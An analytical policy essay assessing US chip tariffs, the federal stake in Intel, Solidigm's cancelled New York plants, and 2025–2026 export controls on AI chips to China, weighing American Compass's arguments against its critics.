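American Compass concluded in *The Tariff Tally* (March 2026) that "success has not yet been achieved". It argued that the costs had been low, with no surge in inflation, and that manufacturing had strengthened. New orders had risen, and manufacturing productivity had grown at an annual rate of 1.6% over three quarters after a decade of decline. But the group found no broad surge in investment, which it regarded as the most important measure for the coming year. It partly blamed frequent changes in tariff rates, the lack of legislation and Trump's interest in a grand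 bargain with China. It accepted that the case for tariffs would "weaken considerably" if the investment never came.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes the tariffs, published a reply by York and Durante, *American Compass's "Tariff Tally" Doesn't Add Up*, which broke down the growth in output by industry. Between April 2025 and February 2026, output of computers, communications equipment and semiconductors rose by 7.6%, and output of electrical equipment rose by 5.9%. Output of wood products and furniture, which had tariff protection, fell by more than 2%. The government had exempted much of the trade in computers and chips from tariffs, and the AI boom was raising demand for them. Manufacturing therefore grew fastest where tariffs protected it least, which is a serious problem for American Compass's explanation.

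York and Durante also argue that American Compass looks at the wrong prices. A tariff can bring production home only if imports stay more expensive relative to American goods, so low inflation is weak evidence that it is working. This is correct, though American Compass described goods prices that rose and then levelled off, which is compatible with a lasting change in relative prices. Their figures on foreign investment are more damaging to American Compass's case. Foreign companies invested less in American businesses in 2025 than in any of the previous four years, and most of that was reinvested profit. The car quota is supposed to have increased foreign investment, although the Japanese plants also took most of a decade to arrive.

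### The tariff on AI chips

The chip tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a different law from the one used for the tariffs that the Supreme Court rejected. Section 232 allows the president to impose duties after the Commerce Department finds that imports threaten national security. Commerce opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025 and reported in December that the United States could not make enough chips to meet its own demand.

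Although that finding allowed Trump to tax every imported chip, he imposed a 25% duty, from 15 January 2026, on only a narrow class of them. The class probably contains two main products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The order defines the class by two bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth. Laptop chips fall below the bands, and Nvidia's newest AI chips exceed them.

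Chips within the bands are still exempt from the duty if the importer declares one of seven uses, including American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and government work. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips bound for China. Under export rules issued at the same time, an H200 made in Taiwan must enter the United States for independent testing before it can go to a Chinese buyer. The 25% duty applies on entry, and the government does not refund it when the chip leaves. Trump had already said that he wanted 25% of these sales. The tariff does almost nothing as industrial policy, because an American company that buys Taiwanese chips for an American data centre pays no more than before.

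ITIF welcomed the restraint and said a broader tariff would be "the wrong direction". The order raises the possibility of a broader tariff on chips, chipmaking equipment and products containing them, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad tariff is coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

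The data-centre exemption is also under review. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association's members include some of the largest data-centre operators, so the estimate is probably at the high end.

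*Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early December, after the groundbreaking for TSMC's new Arizona fab, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. A day earlier, the US Trade Representative had proposed extra duties on South Korea, whose two big memory makers hold more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the working memory in computers and the basis of high-bandwidth memory. Only the first measure in this table is a tariff that importers actually pay.

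| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25% tariff on a narrow class of AI chips | In force since 15 January |
| End of the exemption for US data centres | Under review; report due on 1 July but still unpublished in late August |
| Broad chip tariff with relief for companies that build in America | Proposal |
| Extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products | Proposal of 3 December |
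| Tariffs of up to 300% on companies without American plants | Threat of 4 December |

### Who pays for a tariff with an offset

Like a CHIPS Act grant, a tariff that exempts companies investing in America is meant to encourage that investment, but different people pay for it. Suppose a foreign chipmaker sells $100 million of memory to an American server maker under a broad 25% tariff. The importer owes $25 million at the border. If the chipmaker keeps its price the same, the server maker pays $125 million in total. If the chipmaker cuts its price to keep the customer, it bears part of the duty. Most of the studies that York and Durante cite found that American importers bore 86 to 95% of the 2025 tariffs.

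If the chipmaker agrees to build an American fab and earns a full exemption, nobody owes the $25 million. But if its competitors still pay the duty and the market price has risen to $125 million, the exempt chipmaker can also charge $125 million and keep the extra $25 million. American buyers then pay for its new fab, much as American car buyers paid the quota rent to Japanese carmakers. If every competitor also earns an exemption, the price stays at $100 million and the chipmaker gains only by avoiding the duty.

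With a grant, the memory still costs $100 million and taxpayers cover the extra cost of the fab. The fab in the earlier example needed $3 billion, and its owner would have to import $12 billion of chips to save that much through exemption from a 25% duty. An offset is therefore worth most to companies that already sell heavily in America and nothing to a new company with no imports. It is also less dependable than a grant contract, since it loses value if a later president lowers the tariff. Cass's complaint about changeable tariffs applies especially to a fab, which takes years to build and decades to pay off.

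The exemption could also be too generous to change much. All five makers of leading-edge chips are already building in the United States, so a rule that exempts any company with an American project would exempt all of them. Officials could tie relief to the size of each investment, but they would then have to negotiate with each company separately, and critics of industrial policy expect such negotiations to lead to favouritism.

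### The government's stake in Intel

Trump had already struck such a bargain with Intel. On 7 August 2025 he demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged conflicts of interest. AEI's *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall?* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, recounts that Tan went to the White House and the administration proposed taking a shareholding in return for Trump's support. Two weeks later the government agreed to convert $8.9 billion of federal funding into about 10% of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a separate defence programme. Intel had already received $2.2 billion under the Act.

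Lincicome described the terms of the government's Intel stake in The Dispatch's *Intel Again, Unfortunately*. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so it received about $10.8 billion in shares for $8.9 billion. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company sells part of its foundry business, a clause meant to keep Intel in manufacturing. The government has no board seats and must normally vote with the board, but it may vote as it likes on some matters, including any change in Intel's relationship with the government.

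Lutnick's defence was that taxpayers should get something for their money. But ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* points out that a company that must hand over shares equal in value to its grant has sold part of itself to raise the money, and still faces the extra cost of building in America. Intel gave up shares worth more than the cash, though according to CBS News the administration also dropped the benchmarks Intel had to meet before it could collect. That may have been worth a good deal to Intel, whose Ohio plant was years late. But those benchmarks were also the public's assurance that Intel would build the fabs. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* attacks the deal from the left on this ground, arguing that taxpayers took on risk without gaining control.

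The better defence of the government's stake in Intel is strategic. Intel is the only large American company that both designs advanced processors and makes them in its own American fabs, and its foundry business lost $13 billion in 2024. In Stratechery's *Intel and the Least Bad Option*, Ben Thompson called the stake a terrible idea but supported it because he thought the alternative was worse. McCarthy (2025) argued in *Intel Deal* that the stake was realism and that part of the American right had favoured industrial policies this bold for decades. AEI accepted Intel's importance but would have preferred the administration to signal that it would allow a purchase of Intel, such as the one Qualcomm had approached the company about in 2024.

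Cass and his colleagues do not appear to have taken a public position on the Intel stake. American Compass's closest proposal is a national development bank, which would also support private companies with public money, but through a permanent institution.

Lincicome's main prediction in 2025 was that politics would start to influence the decisions of Intel, its customers and its rivals. He revisited it in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026), where he counts 31 federal shareholding deals, more than a dozen of them based on the CHIPS Act, which does not expressly allow the government to hold shares. He reports that Trump and Lutnick pressed Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which was still unconfirmed in August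 2026. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced arrangements with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

These episodes support the prediction, but they also show the administration using encouragement and threats to find customers for Intel's foundry, which badly needs them. Schmidt's office had no means to attract those customers. Any long-term benefit to Intel depends on their staying after the pressure stops, and by August the foundry was still losing money heavily.

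Intel's share price is poor evidence on this question. It rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the deal, then fell by almost 40% between June and August 2026. It was still more than three times its level at the time of the deal, which would make the government's shares worth over $30 billion. The government sold its General Motors shares within a few years of rescuing that company, so Lincicome goes too far when he calls the Intel gain an illusion because the government is unlikely to sell. His stronger argument is that investors may be paying for political favour. Cato estimates that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry's, though Lincicome accepts that Tan's turnaround plan explains part of the difference. The Wall Street Journal was more favourable in July, in an article that CSET lists as *The White House Made Fixing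 Intel Its Pet Project. It's Working* (2026).

### Solidigm's cancelled plants

Tariff threats and shareholdings both push companies to build in America, but export controls can discourage them from doing so. Solidigm, a subsidiary of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, has cancelled two plants it planned to build in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. The plants would have made NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off.

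Lee reports that SK Hynix wanted to help pay for the plants with revenue from NAND sales, which it hoped to increase by expanding its factory in Dalian, China. The expansion needed American chipmaking equipment, and the US government has not granted the export licences. The export controls are intended to limit what China can make, but in this case they also removed part of the planned funding for the American plants. That project is more than ten times the size of SK Hynix's other American project, a $4 billion packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana.

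The licences may not be the only reason. SK Hynix also postponed Solidigm's planned stock-market listing in October, citing market volatility, and $45 billion is a lot to spend on a product whose price swings sharply. Supporters of strict CHIPS Act guardrails feared that American subsidies would free up a company's cash for China, but SK Hynix was counting on production in China to help finance fabs in New York. A higher tariff on Korean memory would not have closed that funding gap, because it would have made it more expensive to stay out of America without providing money to build there.

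## Keeping AI chips from China, 2025 and 2026

American Compass wants subsidies and tariffs to bring chipmaking to the United States, and export controls to keep the best AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. Export controls ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it.

### The joint playbook

In May 2025 American Compass published *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (Yu, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), a book of policy proposals on science, industry and defence, with the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. Griswold was one of the editors and Cass wrote about taxes, but outside authors wrote the chapters on the AI supply chain.

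Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed tightening an export rule that smugglers could exploit. The rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, let a company in most countries import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. A smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and start ordering. Burga suggested cutting the limit to 200 chips in likely smuggling hubs, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. The Trump administration announced that same month that it would rescind the rule, which soon made his proposal moot.

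One of Burga's security features, which checks a chip's location, has lasted longer. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check cannot identify the building a chip is in, but it can often show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there.

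Tim Fist, also of the Institute for Progress, proposed "Special Compute Zones" for data centres that use at least five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would speed up permits there and move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. In return, companies would have to protect their AI models against foreign state hackers. Brady Helwig and Arrian Ebrahimi wanted Congress to fund the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body created by the CHIPS Act, for another five years and push it towards riskier research. Dean Woodley Ball wrote about producing critical minerals, and Charles Yang wrote about financing demand for them.

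Burga warned that blanket bans covering dozens of countries weaken American companies and encourage foreign buyers to design American parts out of their products. Burga thought no security feature was reliable enough to justify selling advanced chips to China.

### "Stop Selling the Rope"

American Compass set out its own position in late 2025 in *Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. The paper argues for ending all sales of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

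The historical part of American Compass's case is a four-step pattern, "Acquire → Indigenize → Dominate → Weaponize". Foreign companies first hand over their technology, either as partners in joint ventures or because Beijing forces them to. Chinese companies then build their own versions and use subsidies to help push foreign rivals out of the market. Finally, Beijing uses its control of supply to pressure other countries politically. American Compass's examples include solar panels (China's world share passed 80% by 2021), lithium-ion batteries (75%) and rare-earth processing (90%). Around 2000, American executives argued that selling to China would make it depend on American technology. American Compass calls this argument the "addiction thesis" and sees Nvidia repeating it.

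These shares show that China came to dominate, but not how much foreign technology contributed compared with subsidies, scale or cheap energy. The pattern also fits chipmaking equipment better than chips. A Chinese fab that buys a lithography machine learns to make chips with it, while a company that buys a finished GPU learns much less about making one. American Compass answers that imported chips give Chinese companies computing power until Chinese chips are good enough to replace the imports.

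American Compass's economic argument is that when supply is short, chips sold to China can come at the expense of American users. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "everything's sold out", and high-bandwidth memory was also short. Nvidia earns the same money from either buyer, but the country does not gain the same amount, which is the externality argument that Cass makes for tariffs. The argument holds only to the extent that the Chinese and American orders need the same scarce memory and packaging. Because it also depends on supply being short, it would not justify a permanent ban.

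American Compass makes a military argument for keeping AI chips from China. It points out that software used to inspect factories can also guide weapons, and that Chinese policy deliberately merges civilian and military research. Its evidence that the Chinese army has sought Nvidia chips is weaker because it comes from an analyst's social media posts.

### Five measures and one awkward chip

American Compass would ban the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese entities, including shell companies with Chinese owners, and stop them from using such chips remotely. It would also ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. It would give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, because the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's enforcement budget. It would also require chips and equipment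 to transmit their location and give whistleblowers a secure channel for reporting smuggling.

The equipment ban would hurt allies most. ASML cannot sell China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, but it can sell many of the older deep-ultraviolet ones. American Compass cites a congressional finding that China accounted for 70% of those sales in 2024. Chinese fabs are trying to make finer chips with these machines, though this produces more defects. If the Netherlands and Japan do not tighten their own rules, American Compass wants Washington to restrict foreign products that rely on American technology.

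American Compass proposes a ban on all data-centre chips as well as numerical limits. One limit is a total processing performance of 4,800, or 2,400 for a chip that also has a high enough total processing performance per square millimetre. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia designed its H20 for China to stay under such limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the lower limit. But it exchanges data with its memory at 4 terabytes a second, almost three times the 1.4 that American Compass would allow. A language model has to read its stored parameters repeatedly as it writes an answer, and slow memory leaves a fast processor idle. The H20 is therefore much better at running models than its processing score suggests. The ban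 on data-centre chips would cover the H20 anyway, so the numerical limits would matter mainly for chips sold for other uses, such as gaming.

### How large is the American lead?

American Compass cites an estimate that American companies produced the equivalent of 3.67 million Nvidia B300s in 2025. It counts each B300 as five of Huawei's 910C chips, so the American total equals about 18 million 910Cs. That is about 23 times Huawei's expected output of about 800,000 chips, some of which were weaker than the 910C.

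The multiplication is correct, but the factor of five looks high. American Compass also says that 300,000 910Cs match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a ratio of three to one, and the B300 is an upgraded B200. With a factor of three, the American total falls to 11 million and the lead to about 14 times, which is still enormous. TSMC makes most of the chips counted as American in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells them around the world, so the figure does not measure the compute available in the United States.

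American Compass gives two inconsistent figures for America's lead over China in available compute. It says America has ten times China's capacity, but also that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's compute and China 14%, a ratio of just over five to one. Cass used "five-fold" in testimony to Congress in January 2026.

Even the figure of five is uncertain. The shares come from a dataset of AI supercomputers built by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity in early 2025. Chinese owners have good reason to hide their machines. The dataset also counts computing power by the country where the machines are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not add to China's share.

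In a Washington Post article, Cass credited export controls with raising the American share from 51% in October 2022 to 74%, while China's fell from 33% to 14%. The controls probably contributed, but American companies were also spending far more on data centres than anyone else, which would have raised the American share even without controls.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China, then reversed the ban a few months later. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

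That autumn Cass signed a letter supporting the GAIN AI Act, MacKenzie reported in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. The bill would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. It applied the scarcity argument directly and was much milder than a ban, since China could still have bought whatever Americans did not want. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

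In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. In January the Commerce Department published the terms, which applied in addition to the 25% tariff. Nvidia could ship China up to half as many H200s as it sold in the United States, and had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders and that buyers would keep the chips from the Chinese military. Khawam puts the limit at nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese fabs were expected to produce in 2026. Critics at the Center for a New American Security doubted that anyone could check what happened to the chips once they reached China.

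Cass testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the day after the rule came out. He quoted the administration's AI Action Plan on denying advanced compute to adversaries and said the H200 decision contradicted it. He blamed executives who put short-term profit first, and asked Congress to intervene through the AI OVERWATCH Act.

The committee approved that bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2. As Khawam describes it, the January version would have banned all sales to China of chips more powerful than the H200. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence for the H200 itself, and Congress could have passed a resolution to stop the sale. The bill would also have banned any new chip that met the H200 tier's processing limits, to prevent Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fall below the higher limits.

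American Compass praised the bill as "how America First policy looks", although it would still have allowed sales the group wanted to ban. The review's power is also limited, because a president can veto the resolution. Congress has used the same procedure for arms sales since the 1970s, and none of roughly 300 resolutions has blocked a sale. The review would mainly make each sale public and politically harder to approve.

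Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two related bills to the final text on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. They come close to much of what American Compass asked for.

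| American Compass's proposal | Nearest measure in early December 2026 | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling advanced AI chips to China | AI OVERWATCH Act, cleared for the defence bill | Bars chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months; older chips get a 30-day review |
| Ban on remote use | Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November | Requires a licence, and only where a data centre provides "significant" compute |
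| Ban on advanced chipmaking equipment | MATCH Act, cleared for the defence bill | Gives allies 150 days to align their rules; allows servicing with US permission |
| Location checks on chips | Chip Security Act, cleared for the defence bill | Accepts inventory monitoring as an alternative |

H200 sales to China have stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then ended shipments without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending its permission. Those chips are unexpected evidence for the scarcity argument, since they had used up memory and packaging capacity but were benefiting nobody.

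### Do sales make China dependent?

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the main strategic case for selling chips to China. He argued that Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American chips, and that refusing to sell gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and the revenue to improve. Huang made the commercial case, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

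Cass told Congress that the industry's arguments contradict each other, because it sometimes says China is about to become dependent on American chips and sometimes says China is about to catch up. But Sacks's version is consistent, because he argues that China will become dependent if America sells it chips and will catch up faster if America doesn't.

The better reply is that Beijing does not intend to become dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips. Beijing was reportedly approving some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips. Since then it has held back most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license, so the sales give the United States little leverage.

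This does not completely refute Sacks. In the four years to 2026, Washington banned chip sales, allowed them, banned them again and then allowed them again, and any government would hesitate to rely on such a supplier. Steady sales from the start might have made China more dependent on American chips, though its policy of self-reliance in chips is older than the controls. Some analysts also think Beijing refused chips to bargain for better ones. Tang and Tran add that each new monitoring condition gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic suppliers, which is a drawback of the location checks that American Compass wants.

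The revenue argument for selling chips to China has weakened. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on overseas data centres could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said orders for newer chips would make up for it. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, losing China costs it little. If supply caught up with demand, the loss would grow, and Chinese competitors could also use their home market to finance exports.

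Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Brookings, Reason and the American Action Forum have raised similar concerns about revenue and Chinese substitution, or objected to the controls as protectionist. The protectionism charge fits the GAIN AI Act best, because giving American buyers priority favours American AI companies and hurts chipmakers and foreign customers, whatever it does for security. The charge fits a ban aimed at China's military less well, and some scholars at AEI, which usually supports free trade, want tighter controls. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued on behalf of the chip industry that Congress should keep the new restrictions out of the defence bill. Solidigm's cancelled plants in New York suggest that the costs also extend beyond Nvidia.

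### Has China fallen further behind?

American Compass predicted in 2025 that if America limited China's access to compute, China would fall "further and further behind", because each generation of AI models needs more compute. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best American ones, so there is little sign that the gap in quality is widening. The foreword to the playbook that American Compass had helped to publish had already noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had beaten OpenAI's best model on several tests at a tenth of the cost, despite the controls.

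But the forecast assumed that the controls would work, and Chinese developers kept getting American chips. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China, according to Technopolis News. An export lawyer quoted there thinks much of this training could have happened in data centres outside China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

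This evidence weakens both sides' arguments. American Compass reported in 2025 that developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. If the leading models still rely on Nvidia a year later, years of controls have not made China self-sufficient in the most advanced chips, as Sacks feared they would. But the controls have not kept Nvidia's chips from Chinese developers either, and a stricter ban would not change that without better enforcement.

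American Compass's predictions were partly about model quality, but its economic argument concerns how widely a country can use AI, which depends on total compute. A Chinese company could train an excellent model on rented chips and still lack the capacity to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. Cass made this point at the January hearing when asked whether controls would push China to build its own chips. According to Medill on the Hill, he said Huawei might match some American chips but could make a couple of hundred thousand a year, while American companies made millions.

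The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Burga's 2025 list of likely smuggling hubs included the first four. Developers take months to train a leading model, so the first Chinese models trained entirely under the new rule will probably not appear until well into 2027.
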